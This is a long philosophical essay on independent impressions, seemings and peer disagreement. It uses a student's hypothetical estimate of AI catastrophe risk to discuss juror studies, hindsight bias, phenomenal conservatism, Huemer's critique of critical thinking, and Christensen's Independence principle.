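Nearly everything Nadia knows about AI comes from what other people told her, and it isn't obvious how much of it she has to set aside. Hanson's question about encyclopedias, recorded on the EA Forum, shows the difficulty. He compared someone who has just looked up a fact with someone who vaguely remembers looking it up long ago. Neither meets Salamon and Rayhawk's requirement of having verified the fact, but the first person seems closer to meeting it.

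Barnett's definition works better for this example, because it leaves out only opinions on the question at issue. An encyclopedia's figure for how many chips a factory makes is not an opinion about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so Nadia may use it. She may also use explanations. It seems odd to Barnett that a country could benefit from a large trade deficit, since a household ought to avoid debt, but he believes the economists who say it can. Their agreement doesn't change his inclination, but it might well change if an economist explained the reasons to him step by step.

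But it isn't always clear where one question ends and another begins. If Violet had told Ash outright that "tautology" means a contradiction, this would have been testimony about a word, much like a dictionary entry, and Ash could apparently have kept it. She has to give it up only because Violet wrote down an answer and left her to guess the reason. Similarly, if the researchers say there is a 0.3 chance that companies will build dangerous AI, Nadia can apparently use that number while ignoring what the same people say about catastrophe. But an impression that relied on enough premises taken from other people would not really be independent.

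Poor memory makes this harder. Nadia may be sure that a well-known argument fails but unable to recall whether she found the flaw herself or heard that someone she respects had dismissed it. She should keep the belief in the first case and set it aside in the second, but she can't tell which case she is in.

An impression should sometimes include other people's opinions on the question at issue. Barnett imagines a historian who thinks, unlike other historians, that a certain figure believed *p*. Part of the historian's evidence is that the figure's contemporaries thought so too. Their view is an opinion on the historian's own question, but ignoring it would be absurd, especially if they had talked to the figure. Barnett concedes that historians of philosophy shouldn't always set such opinions aside, and that more work is needed on how inclinations relate to some of the roles he proposes for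 them.

Asking what the impression is for may be a better way to decide which opinions to set aside than leaving out only those of people who share one's evidence. If the aim is to pool historians' views, our historian should leave out the other historians' views, since they will contribute those themselves. The contemporaries are dead, so their evidence will get into the pool only if the historian includes it. Leaving out only the opinions of people who share one's evidence would also let the historian rely on the contemporaries, who knew things that modern scholars don't. But it would let Nadia rely on anyone at an AI company who had seen unpublished results, and her impression would start to look like an ordinary belief.

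Some people could not remove other people's influence even with a perfect memory. A student who learned about AI from teachers who all feared a catastrophe will also have learned from them which objections deserve an answer and which are silly. The student has no earlier estimate to go back to and no particular opinion to divide out. But everybody learns to argue from somebody, and a logician's proof is still her own even if a teacher showed her how to write proofs. By Barnett's test, whether the student's impression is independent depends on whether the student could now defend those standards without appealing to the teachers, which the student may not know.

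### Jurors

Barnett compares an inclination to the verdict of jurors who must disregard a video. Psychologists have often tested whether people can disregard evidence, usually with volunteers who read about or watch an invented trial. One group never encounters a particular piece of evidence, a second hears it without any objection, and a third hears it, but the judge then tells them to disregard it. If the instruction works, the third group should convict about as often as the first.

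Telling jurors to disregard evidence generally doesn't work very well. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and the instruction did not eliminate the effect, though it may work better when the judge gives a reason. The instruction can even backfire. In a 1950s University of Chicago project, mock jurors deciding damages awarded an average of $46,000 when the judge told them to ignore the defendant's insurance, compared with $37,000 when they heard about it without objection.

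A recent experiment gave less clear results. Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, gave 624 people an account of a man who had shot somebody in a bar fight and claimed self-defence. Some of them also learned about an old conviction, and telling them to disregard it made no significant difference to their verdicts. But learning about the conviction made no significant difference either, so there may have been no influence to remove. Adding four further measures, including a promise beforehand to disregard such evidence, seemed to help a little. The odds of a guilty verdict were 1.47 times as high without them. This result was barely significant on a test that looked only for a difference in the predicted direction (p = 0.049), and the four groups did not differ significantly overall.

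Jurors may also be unwilling rather than unable to disregard what they have heard. Sandberg and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a forbidden wiretap, in which mock jurors convicted more often if they thought the police had obtained it illegally than if they thought it was unreliable. Perhaps they did not want to free a man whom good evidence showed to be guilty. Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan (1981), in *Inadmissible evidence and juror verdicts*, found that forbidden evidence influenced their 288 mock jurors when it favoured acquittal but not when it favoured conviction. This also looks more like unwillingness than inability.

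Nadia resembles the jurors with the illegal but reliable wiretap, because she has to set aside opinions that she thinks are probably right. But she has less reason to cheat than a juror does, because her impression doesn't determine whether anyone goes to prison, and she can still use those opinions when she decides what to believe.

### Outcomes and other people's numbers

Experiments on hindsight are closer to Nadia's situation, since the volunteers give probabilities and have no defendant to worry about. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, each with four possible outcomes. Some students estimated each outcome's probability without knowing what had happened. Others were told, often falsely, that one of the four had occurred, and on average they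 rated that outcome 10.8 percentage points more likely than the first group did.

Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have done if they hadn't known the outcome. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who didn't know it, which was not significantly less than the earlier difference of 10.8. Knowing the outcome also affected which details seemed important. Students who read of a British victory gave more weight to British officers having learned caution from early defeats. Those who tried to ignore the victory thought they would have seen the importance of this detail anyway.

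Fischhoff's favoured explanation is that people who hear an outcome immediately fit it together with everything else they know. If so, they are in the same position as Ash with the word "tautology", except that they have changed their minds about many small things without noticing.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the experiment and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which is fairly large. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an average effect of only 0.12 standard deviations when they pooled all their comparisons. The other failed study, by Pinto in 2024, has a similar title and describes its result in almost the same words, so it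 may not be a separate test. The effect in this kind of experiment could be much smaller than Fischhoff thought.

Other evidence suggests that intending to ignore information is not enough. The participants in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* judged medical decisions after learning how they had turned out. Even those who agreed that they shouldn't consider the outcome rated decisions better when the outcome was good.

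Nadia, though, has to set aside a number that other people believe, rather than a fact such as an outcome. Psychologists call the pull of a number one has just seen *anchoring*. In four experiments, people moved their estimates towards advice even when the experimenters had told them it was useless, and not only because they had decided to give it some weight. Professional judges may be no better. According to a brief secondhand summary in The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges*, judges in one study awarded 172% more compensation after learning something in settlement talks that they knew they had to ignore.

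If Nadia has the same trouble, her reported impression will be too close to the researchers' view. If she removed a factor of 2 instead of 3.8, she would report 0.26, and her disagreement with them would look about half as large as it is. She could also overcorrect, as some mock jurors do when they try so hard to ignore damaging evidence that they lean towards the defendant. The experiments make undercorrecting seem more likely, but they don't provide a correction she could apply to her own number.

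### Writing it down first

Finney's bean guessers avoided the problem by writing down their guesses before they heard any others. Remembering a guess is less reliable than writing it down. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were to happen during the trips. When the same people tried to recall their answers between two weeks and six months later, they overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they thought had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events they thought had not.

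Nadia doesn't know yet whether there will be a catastrophe, but her memory could shift anyway. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes an experiment by Groß and colleagues in which people misremembered their earlier estimates after learning facts about *other* things of the same kind. A dated note would be much safer than her memory, though her year of study may protect her a little. Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage (2003), in *Hindsight bias*, cite a review of earlier experiments in which people with more experience of a task showed less hindsight bias.

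Psychologists who study advice use the same precaution. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, describes the usual procedure, in which a person makes an estimate, receives advice and then makes a final estimate. The amount of advice taken is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

For Nadia this is (0.15 − 0.40) / (0.10 − 0.40) ≈ 0.83, so she moved five-sixths of the way to the researchers' view. Most people in these experiments move too little, even when the advice comes from an expert. Treffenstädt reports more support for two explanations of this than for the idea that people cling to their first estimate. One is that people know their own reasons better than the adviser's, and the other is that they overrate their own judgement. Both would apply whether or not Nadia wrote down 0.40.

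Nadia should, however, keep her note to herself until the researchers have answered. A study summarised by OBHDP (2024), the newsletter of a journal on decision-making, found that people who included their own estimate when asking for advice made less accurate decisions. If Nadia gives her 0.40 first, the researchers' replies may no longer be independent of her estimate.

A note also goes out of date. If Nadia has since found a mistake in her reasoning or met a good new argument, the 0.40 she wrote last January is no longer her impression, for the same reason that Ash's first answer is no longer her inclination once she has found a slip. Nadia could make a new note each time she meets an important argument, ideally before she finds out who accepts it. Making the note first is often impossible, because people usually present arguments to defend their own views, so she will learn the argument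 and who accepts it at the same time.

So it matters a good deal when someone formed the impression they report. If Nadia has a note from before she spoke to the researchers, we can be fairly confident that their estimates didn't influence her 0.40. If she worked it out afterwards, it is still some evidence of how she reads the arguments, but we should suspect that the researchers influenced it, probably towards their own view. Even her earliest note is independent only of people she had not yet heard from when she wrote it.

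## Whether an independent impression is a seeming

Grace defined an impression as your own sense of what seems true, and people who report one often begin with "it seems to me". Philosophers use the noun *seeming* for a state in which something appears true to a person, whether or not they believe it. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines are the same length, but the one with inward-pointing arrowheads at its ends looks longer than the one with outward-pointing arrowheads. If you measure the lines, you will stop believing that it is longer, but it will still look longer.

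In *Seemings as Sui Generis*, McAllister uses the illusion to argue that a seeming is not a belief. If it were, anyone who knew about the illusion would have contradictory beliefs about the lines and be irrational whenever they looked at them, which is hard to accept. Nadia doesn't believe 0.40 and isn't irrational for reporting it, so her impression resembles a seeming in at least this respect.

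Seemings need not involve the senses. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) is the claim that a fully rational person does not believe both *p* and not-*p*. This probably seemed true to you as soon as you read it, although you didn't learn it by sight or hearing. Philosophers call this an intellectual seeming, or an intuition. If Nadia's 0.40 is a seeming, it must be an intellectual one.

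### Phenomenal conservatism

It would matter to Nadia if her impression were a seeming, because some philosophers think that seemings justify beliefs. Michael Huemer calls this view *phenomenal conservatism*. He wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*, where the principle amounts to this, with *P* standing for any claim:

If it seems to you that *P*, and you have no defeaters, then you thereby have at least some justification for believing that *P*.

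A *defeater* is information that removes or weakens a justification. If a stick half under water looks bent but feels straight, you have a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the claim is false. If an object looks red and you learn that a red light is shining on it, you have an undercutting defeater, because the object may still be red but you can no longer tell by looking.

The word "thereby" means that the seeming provides the justification by itself. Moretti explains in *Inferential seemings and the problem of reflective awareness* that you don't also need to believe that your faculties are reliable, or even that you have the seeming.

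Huemer has changed his wording a little. *Philosophy 5340*, a set of course notes on his 2001 book *Skepticism and the Veil of Perception*, quotes the original principle, on which a seeming provides "at least prima facie justification", meaning justification that holds unless something defeats it. Moretti takes this to be enough justification for belief. By the time of *Compassionate phenomenal conservatism* (2007), Huemer claimed only that a seeming provides some justification, because he worried that a weak or wavering one might not provide enough. Nadia's impression, if it is a seeming at all, may well be wavering.

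One of Huemer's arguments is that rejecting the principle is self-defeating. He thinks that every belief that could be justified ultimately rests on how things seem, including the belief that seemings justify nothing. So if seemings justify nothing, nobody can be justified in believing so. Laurence BonJour replies that perhaps only some seemings justify beliefs. On that view, someone who trusts the seeming that three plus three is six may reasonably doubt that a seeming about the next seventy years of technology justifies anything.

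### An experience or a pull

Philosophers also disagree about what seemings are. McAllister lists George Bealer, Huemer and Elijah Chudnoff among those who think a seeming is a distinct kind of experience, which we can't analyse as a belief or an inclination to believe. On this view, a seeming differs from other states in how it feels, which William Tolhurst described as "the feel of truth". Chudnoff thinks we have such experiences when we consider abstract questions, and that they are our basic source of justification for beliefs about those questions.

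Ernest Sosa instead compares seemings to the pull we feel from conflicting considerations when making up our minds. McAllister takes him to mean that a seeming is a conscious inclination to believe, and groups him with Earlenbaugh and Molyneux, who say that intuitions are inclinations to believe.

Huemer objects that people can be inclined to believe something that doesn't seem true to them, for instance because they want there to be life after death. Someone who agrees with Sosa could answer this by counting as seemings only the inclinations that come from considering the question itself. Huemer's other objection is harder to answer. When something seems true to us, he says, that explains why we are inclined to believe it, so the seeming can't be the inclination.

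Sosa's description fits Nadia's year of study quite well. She felt pulled both by arguments that AI is dangerous and by arguments that it isn't, and she ended up at 0.40. But this makes 0.40 the result of those pulls rather than another pull.

### Why an impression looks like a seeming

The main reason to classify an independent impression as a seeming is that it persists after a person defers to another source. The maths student in *Six Roles for Inclination* accepts the book's answer of 4, but 3 still seems correct to them, much as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal. Merely remembering a past belief that the answer was 3 would not feel like this.

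Barnett is in a similar state about Newcomb's problem. Taking one box seems right to him when he thinks about it, and he thinks of objections when he meets arguments for taking both. But so many philosophers he respects favour taking both that he would probably bet on their view, though he still considers himself a one-boxer.

The case of Ash and Jet provides another reason. They end up with the same credence, but Barnett suggests that it might seem to Ash that *q* and to Jet that not-*q*, and that each would have something to say in favor of their own answer if they discussed it. Their shared credence can't explain this difference.

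The comparison with the lines is imperfect, because learning how the illusion works doesn't make the lines look equal, whereas a student who finds a mistake in the working will normally stop feeling drawn to 3. This suggests that the student was drawn to 3 because of the working. It doesn't prove that the impression wasn't a seeming, since other intellectual seemings may also fade when we discover what is wrong with them.

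### What 0.40 would feel like

Nadia's estimate is less like the lines than the student's answer is. If she has a seeming, something must seem true to her, and it isn't obvious what. It can't be that there will be a catastrophe, because someone who goes by 0.40 thinks there probably won't be one. *Not So Phenomenal!* (Lasonen-Aarnio, 2017) describes the feel of seemings as coming in degrees of force and vivacity, but force is different from probability, so Nadia's 0.40 isn't the force with which a catastrophe seems true to her. For example, it seems completely obvious that a fair coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads, but it doesn't seem half true that the coin will land heads.

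So it would have to seem to Nadia that the *probability* is 0.40. Yet if somebody secretly changed 0.40 to 0.38 in her notes, she could easily read past it without feeling that anything was wrong, whereas the student would notice if the 3 became a 2.

Huemer raises a similar doubt about an example of Peter Markie's, in which a brain malfunction makes it just seem to someone that a walnut tree was planted on April 24, 1914. Huemer asks what this experience would be like, and whether a human being could have it. We can ask the same about a probability of exactly 0.40. Nadia may have vaguer seemings, for instance that 0.01 would be much too low and 0.95 much too high, but these would fit 0.25 or 0.55 just as well.

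### Whether a seeming can be irrational

Impressions also seem more open to criticism than seemings. McAllister imagines walking past a roulette table and having it seem, for no reason, that the ball will land on red. It would be foolish to bet on this, but you do nothing wrong just by having the seeming. But Jet's inclination rests on a mistake, and Barnett calls it irrational. If impressions can be irrational and seemings can't, then impressions are not seemings.

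One way to resist this argument is to say that seemings can be irrational too. Siegel argues in *An epistemic puzzle* that perception can be irrational, for example when fear or prejudice influences what someone sees. But this doesn't help phenomenal conservatives much, because if a seeming can be irrational, it is hard to see why it should justify a belief.

They could instead blame the person. McAllister discusses a bigot to whom some group of people seems unworthy of respect. He blames the bigot for becoming someone who has such experiences, but calls the experience itself delusive rather than unjustified. Similarly, one could blame Jet for working carelessly without calling the resulting seeming irrational.

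This doesn't address Barnett's criticism that Jet would go back to his wrong answer if he stopped trusting Ash. Phenomenal conservatism apparently implies that doing so would be reasonable. Not-*q* seems true to Jet, and he would no longer have a defeater, so he would have some justification for believing it. Huemer and Barnett therefore seem to disagree about whether an unnoticed mistake in reasoning can give a person a justified belief.

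### Steps that seem right

Huemer takes up this question in his 2016 theory of reasoning, which Moretti describes. Suppose you come home to find your couch shredded, and you know that the cat has been in all day. It seems to you that, in light of this, the cat probably did it. Huemer calls this seeming an *inferential appearance*.

On this theory, your conclusion is justified only if your belief in the evidence is justified independently of the conclusion. It must also seem to you that the conclusion is true or probable in light of the evidence, and this seeming must lead you from your belief in the evidence to the conclusion. Finally, you must have no defeater strong enough to remove the justification altogether. You also rely on a lot of background information, such as that cats have sharp claws and that fabric doesn't shred itself. Huemer says that this information shapes the seeming without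 being present in your mind. In the same way, Nadia's year of study presumably affects what seems to her to follow.

The theory doesn't require that the evidence actually support the conclusion. Huemer imagines a skilled mathematician who carefully completes a proof but misses a subtle mistake in it. She has every reason to think the proof works, and Huemer says it would be irrational for her not to believe the result. If Jet was equally careful, he should be in the same position.

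Chudnoff disagrees in *Inferential Seemings*. He holds that if you believe a conclusion because you see how it follows from some premises, your belief is justified only by the support those premises give it. If they give it none, your belief is unjustified, however good the argument looked. This agrees better with what Barnett says about Jet. Huemer is surely right that Jet can't be expected to reject reasoning he can find no fault in. But Jet's reasoning was bad, and that matters to someone who wants to know how good his impression is.

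Chudnoff also observes that you can see how a conclusion follows without the conclusion itself seeming true. There are 120 ways to choose three things out of ten, and also 120 ways to choose seven. You can prove by algebra that the two numbers are equal, and accept every line of the proof without finding the result obvious. But if you notice that whenever you choose three things to take, you also choose seven to leave behind, the result itself seems true.

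Nadia's estimate is more like the algebra. Suppose again that she multiplied a 0.8 probability that companies build dangerous AI by a 0.5 probability of catastrophe if they do. It may seem to her that companies are likely to build dangerous AI, that their precautions could easily fail, and that multiplying is the right way to combine the two numbers. The 0.40 is a judgement she builds on these seemings, and it need not feel like anything.

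This middle position explains why Nadia might not notice if 0.40 changed to 0.38. It also lets us criticise her estimate without criticising her seemings, because people can reach a poor estimate through steps that each seem right. If an argument has ten steps, and each independently has a 0.95 chance of being correct, someone who checked them one at a time would find nothing alarming, even though the chance that all ten are correct is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

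But the estimate still depends partly on seemings. Nadia may not have calculated the 0.5 from anything, and may have arrived at it the way Greco's juror arrives at a leaning. If she had settled on 0.4 or 0.6, which might have felt just as right, her final answer would have been 0.32 or 0.48. An independent impression of a hard question is therefore probably a judgement based on seemings, some of them rather vague. On a simple question, the impression may be just a seeming.

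### Counting the arguments twice

If Nadia's impression is a seeming, or if seemings justify it, she has some justification for 0.40 unless something defeats that justification. The researchers' estimates may well defeat it, since they are evidence both that the true probability is lower and that she has misjudged the arguments.

Moretti thinks that this kind of justification is fragile even when nobody disagrees. Once you reflect on how something seems to you, you can see that the seeming might have some other explanation, such as an illusion. He argues that you then need independent grounds for ruling out these explanations. Someone who agrees with Huemer could reply that merely imagining an illusion is no reason to distrust your eyes. That is plausible for eyesight, but Nadia's impression has a more ordinary possible explanation, which is that she is a gloomy person. Anyone who reports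 an independent impression is already reflecting on how things seem to them, so they can't avoid the problem by not thinking about it.

Nadia also risks counting the arguments twice. Suppose she began the year at 0.10, which is odds of 1/9, and the arguments multiplied her odds by 6, to 2/3, or a probability of 0.40. If she now treats the fact that the danger seems this great to her as further evidence, and doubles her odds, she will reach 4/3, or about 0.57. If 0.57 then seems right too, she can double her odds again and reach about 0.73, without having learned anything more about AI.

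Richard Foley used a similar example against the view that merely believing something gives you a reason to believe it. In it, someone has almost enough evidence for a claim, believes it anyway, and then counts that belief as the missing support. Huemer agrees that this would be absurd, but says that phenomenal conservatism avoids it by giving weight to appearances instead of beliefs. If someone with almost enough evidence then acquired an appearance that the claim was true, Huemer sees nothing odd in saying that the appearance could make up the difference.

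Whether he is right depends on where the seeming comes from. If you are nearly sure from the timetable that your train has arrived, and then you seem to hear it, you have new evidence. But if Nadia's seeming is only the effect of arguments she has already counted, it adds nothing to them. Chudnoff's principle gives the right result here. Seeing how a conclusion follows lets you base your belief on the premises, but only the premises support it.

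Chudnoff contrasts this with accepting a textbook proof without seeing how one line follows from the one before. You may then be relying partly on trust in the author. Nadia should look out for this, because a conclusion she accepts partly on trust is not wholly an independent impression, even if she can recite the argument for it.

### Seemings with bad causes

Critics of phenomenal conservatism also object that seemings can have bad causes. In Siegel's example, Jill believes for no good reason that Jack is angry, and the belief makes his face look angry to her. If Jill doesn't realise this, phenomenal conservatism implies that the look of his face gives her some justification for the belief that produced it. Similarly, if Nadia was already afraid of AI, an ambiguous incident might look to her like a warning and seem to confirm her fear.

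Huemer has an easy answer to simple wishful thinking, because wanting something to be true is not the same as its seeming true. He can't say this about Jill, to whom Jack really looks angry. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy he says that her belief is justified, and compares her to someone who hallucinates without knowing that their own earlier action caused it. Matthew Skene suggests that critics may be confusing Jill with her belief, and that we should call her irrational but her belief rational. These replies may show that Jill is entitled to go by what she sees, but they don't give anyone else a reason to trust it. Someone who knew how she came to see Jack this way would rightly ignore her report.

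Seemings can also come from a community. Michael Tooley imagines someone to whom it just seems that one religion is true and that they should kill everybody who doesn't follow it. Huemer answers that any normal person would have defeaters for this, since they would know of many conflicting religions and know that people's religious beliefs tend to depend on their upbringing. He adds that a belief with serious consequences may need more justification before anyone acts on it.

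Both replies apply to impressions of AI risk. A student whose teachers all feared a catastrophe could easily find out that equally able students elsewhere learned to think the idea silly. By Huemer's standard, this is a reason for the student to put less trust in how things seem. The students elsewhere have an equally good reason to do the same, so the disagreement doesn't favour either conclusion.

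### Thinking for oneself

Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, argues that thinking for yourself about public controversies is often irresponsible, even though he thinks that seemings justify beliefs. He compares three strategies for an ordinary person who wants to believe what is true and avoid believing what is false. Under "Credulity", you find out what most experts believe and believe it too. Under "Skepticism", you suspend judgement straight away. Under "Critical Thinking", you assess the arguments yourself and base your belief on the impression you form.

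If the experts agree and Critical Thinking leads you to their conclusion, you have gained nothing. If it leads you to a different one, you have probably made a mistake, because they know more than you and have spent longer on the question. If the experts disagree, people better placed than you have failed to settle the question, so you should suspend judgement. Huemer compares this to choosing between two measuring devices, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%. If you can use only one, you should use the more reliable one, even if the other is your own eyes.

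People can, of course, consider both the experts' opinions and their own. Huemer replies that there are so many experts that your own impression should count for very little, and that you will be tempted to give it too much weight. His devices can illustrate how little it might add. Suppose that they make mistakes independently and that yes and no were equally likely answers to begin with. If the devices disagree, the probability that the better one is right is

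(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73.

If the devices agree, the probability that both are right is about 0.86. Someone with both devices would therefore always give the same answer as the better one and still be right 80% of the time, but would know better when to be confident. That is useful to Nadia, who wants a probability rather than a yes or no.

Huemer also describes a student who has passed a course in critical thinking, studies a question in ethics as carefully as he can, and tells a professor his conclusion. The professor wouldn't adopt the view just because the student holds it. Huemer asks why the student should trust his conclusion if the method behind it isn't reliable enough for the professor to do so.

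He allows some exceptions. You may have to think for yourself when you face a decision in your own life that no expert has studied, or when you have good reason to believe that bias has kept the experts from thinking properly.

Barnett answers that students can think for themselves without believing whatever they come up with. Huemer defined Critical Thinking so that people base their beliefs on their impressions, but teachers could instead encourage students to form their own inclinations from the core evidence and base their final opinions mostly on what experts believe. Barnett suggests, without claiming to prove it, that this would help students understand things, explain them without appealing to authority, and prepare for the many questions on which they can't consult an expert.

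Barnett gives an example of the kind of understanding he means. Ash suggests that a species of cicada emerges every 13 years because its predators emerge every 2, 3 or 4 years, and a prime-numbered cycle helps it avoid them. Ash is right, but she stops believing her explanation when Violet says she has found a better one, without saying what it is. Barnett thinks that Ash still arguably has some understanding of the cicadas. Somebody who had only heard that Violet disagreed with Ash would have none.

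Huemer could reply that people who form an impression will still give it too much weight, whatever their teachers say. The advice experiments, in which most people moved too little towards an expert's estimate, suggest this is a real danger. Learning to keep impressions and beliefs apart might reduce it, but it isn't clear by how much.

But there would be no expert opinion to defer to unless some people assessed the arguments for themselves. Huemer accepts this about his own paper, which he addresses to professional philosophers. They can't judge its thesis by asking what the experts think until enough of them have considered it on its merits. The researchers Nadia respects are in the same position on AI, and after a year of study she may be too.

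## Christensen's Independence principle

Nadia could dismiss the researchers by reasoning that the arguments support a probability of catastrophe of 0.40. Since the researchers put it near 0.10, she could conclude that they must have misread the arguments this time, however good their judgment usually is. She could dismiss five thousand researchers this way as easily as five, and each of them could dismiss her in the same way.

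In 2011 David Christensen proposed a principle, which he calls Independence, to explain what is wrong with arguing like this. As formulated by Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, it amounts to this:

When you assess how much someone else's opinion about *P* is worth, in order to decide whether and how far to change your own, you should not rely on the reasoning behind your initial opinion.

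Relying on that reasoning would beg the question by assuming what is in dispute. Someone who did this habitually could dismiss a whole field of experts merely because they disagreed.

Christensen's standard case, Mental Math, takes place in a restaurant. Two friends split the bill, add a 20% tip and round up to a whole dollar, all in their heads. One gets $43 for each share and the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they have disagreed and checked with a calculator, each has been right equally often. Neither is tired, and neither has drunk more wine than the other. Even philosophers who reject Christensen's general view tend to agree that the first friend should become much less confident of $43, and hardly more confident of it than of $45. This is so even if $43 is correct. She can't use her calculation to show that her friend made a mistake, because the disagreement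 gives her a reason to doubt that calculation.

### Setting aside two different things

Independence and an independent impression exclude nearly opposite things, though they are easy to confuse because both involve setting something aside. You form an independent impression by setting aside other people's opinions and using your own reasoning on the question. When you follow Independence, you set aside that reasoning and ask who is likely to be right about the question.

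A careful person forms an independent impression and then applies Independence. Nadia first goes through the arguments, ignoring what the researchers think, and gets 0.40. Without this impression, she would have nothing of her own to contribute. She then sets the arguments aside and considers how she and the researchers compare as judges of questions like this. If she ignored Independence, she would probably find it obvious that the researchers were wrong. Finally, she decides how far to move from 0.40 toward the researchers' number, using weights she chose without relying on the arguments.

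Christensen has had to do this with his own work. He defends *conciliationism*, the view that learning of a peer's disagreement usually requires a substantial change of credence, and many excellent epistemologists reject it. In an interview with the website 3:16 AM, he says he is significantly less confident in it than he would be if they all accepted it. He also suspects he is still a bit more confident than he should be according to conciliationism.

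*Conciliation without Command* (Chaturvedi and Kashyap, 2026) treats Independence as a norm for managing one's own beliefs rather than a rule of courtesy. Fabienne Peter has argued that peers who discuss a question should give way because they are accountable to each other. Chaturvedi and Kashyap reply that a peer's disagreement matters as evidence of one's own fallibility, and that people have reason to give way to absent peers too. Nadia would have to follow Independence even if she had never met the researchers and had only read their estimates.

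### Alicia's drug

Disagreement is only one sign that a person may have reasoned badly. In *Formulating Independence* (2019), Christensen restates the principle to cover the others, using a deliberately artificial case called Logic on Drugs. A reliable source tells Alicia that Karla was born in May if and only if Kayla wasn't, and that either Kayla was born in May or the twins Layla and Lola were. Alicia correctly concludes that Karla wasn't born in May unless Layla was. If Karla was born in May, then Kayla wasn't, so the twins were.

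Alicia is 0.99 confident of her conclusion. Then she learns that, before she started reasoning, somebody slipped her a drug that affects this kind of reasoning. People who have taken it feel perfectly clear-headed, but 30% of the conclusions they are confident of are wrong. Alicia has taken it at parties, with the same error rate. She lowers her confidence to about 0.7.

She would be mistaken to argue that, because the two facts are true and her conclusion follows from them, the drug can't have affected her today. The facts are true and the conclusion does follow, but she would be using the same reasoning to show that her reasoning is sound.

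Christensen calls the 0.7 an *independent hypothetical credence*. To find it, Alicia sets aside the support that the two facts give her conclusion. She then asks how likely the conclusion is to be true, given that someone with this drug in her system reached a credence of 0.99 in it from those facts. In effect, she treats herself as a measuring device and asks how far to trust its reading. The resulting credence can also be higher than the original one. Someone who hopes to go hiking might look at the weather data, arrive at 0.5 for rain, and then learn that their forecasts tend to be too optimistic. Their independent hypothetical credence in rain should be higher than 0.5.

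Nadia's 0.40 contributes to her all-things-considered belief in the same way. It is a reading, and she has to judge from outside how reliable such readings are. It has no special authority just because it comes from her own best thinking. If her past forecasts of disaster were twice as high as they should have been, she might treat 0.40 as nearer 0.20 before considering the researchers. To make that correction, she needs the uncorrected number she gets from the arguments. If she had already lowered her impression to 0.20 because of her record, halving it again would count the record twice.

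Independence lets a person use some facts about her reasoning when she judges how reliable she is. Suppose one of the friends in the restaurant knows that the other is bad at sums with 7s in them, and today's bill has three 7s. She may use this to keep more of her confidence, even though she also used the figures on the bill to calculate her answer. She may also use the fact that she felt clear-headed. These are facts *about* her reasoning, and she could have said before the bill arrived how much they would matter. But she may not use the reasoning's cogency, meaning whether it really supports $43. Similarly, Nadia may take into account that her argument is long and that long arguments often go wrong, but not her own judgment that it is sound. Independence restricts only how she judges reliability, and Christensen makes this point as part of his reply to Kelly's charge that conciliationists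 throw evidence away.

The version described so far assumes that the person formed a credence before learning of any reason to doubt it. That is often false, because people usually know that a question is controversial before they study it. In his final version, Christensen therefore starts with the credence that *would be rational* on the first-order evidence. He then considers how likely *P* is, given that someone relevantly like the person had adopted that credence.

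This suits his purpose, which is to work out what credence a person's whole evidence makes rational. But the calculation starts from what the arguments about AI really support, so it doesn't use the independent impression, which for Nadia is the 0.40 she got from them. She can't apply this version directly, because without asking anyone else she can only find out what the arguments support by weighing them, and that gives her 0.40. In practice she has to use the earlier version, which starts from the credence a person actually reached.

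### One voice in a hundred

Someone could accept that their impression is only a reading and still want to give it a little extra weight. Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) argues against this. Suppose you and a friend judge a series of horse races, and at the start you have no reason to think either of you is the better judge. Nobody tells you which horses won. You compare judgments, and whenever you disagree, you are 70% confident that you are right. After 20 disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about 14. If we treat the races as independent, you would be about 95% confident that you had been right more often than your friend.

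You would have discovered that you are the better judge just by noticing how often your friend disagreed with you. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*, and Elga thinks it is absurd. It would be absurd even if you were the better judge, because comparing answers gives you no evidence of that.

Elga concludes that if you expected beforehand to be right in half of your disagreements, you should be 50% confident that you are right when one arises. If you expected your friend to be mistaken in 80% of disagreements in hot weather, and it is hot, you should be 80% confident that your friend is mistaken. "Beforehand" here means setting aside your reasoning about the disputed question, even if you did it years before you met this friend, and asking what you would expect without it. Setting that reasoning aside is very close to what Independence requires.

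Someone who gives a friend's opinion the same weight as their own can end up more confident than either of them was. Christensen imagines being 0.92 confident of something, having already allowed for the chance of a mistake, and then finding that a friend with the same evidence is 0.91 confident. Taking the midpoint would make him slightly less confident, but the friend's answer suggests that he has not made a mistake, so he should become more confident. Nadia's simple average is therefore only one way for her to treat six people as equals.

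Elga also raises what he calls the problem of self-trust. If 99 people you regard as peers have considered a question, your own careful thought seems to count for only one hundredth of the total, and you might as well have taken a poll. Elga accepts that they should outweigh you if they reached their views independently. If each of the 99 has a 0.6 chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 99 people as good at arithmetic as you all got the same answer to a sum and yours was different, you would be foolish to stick to it.

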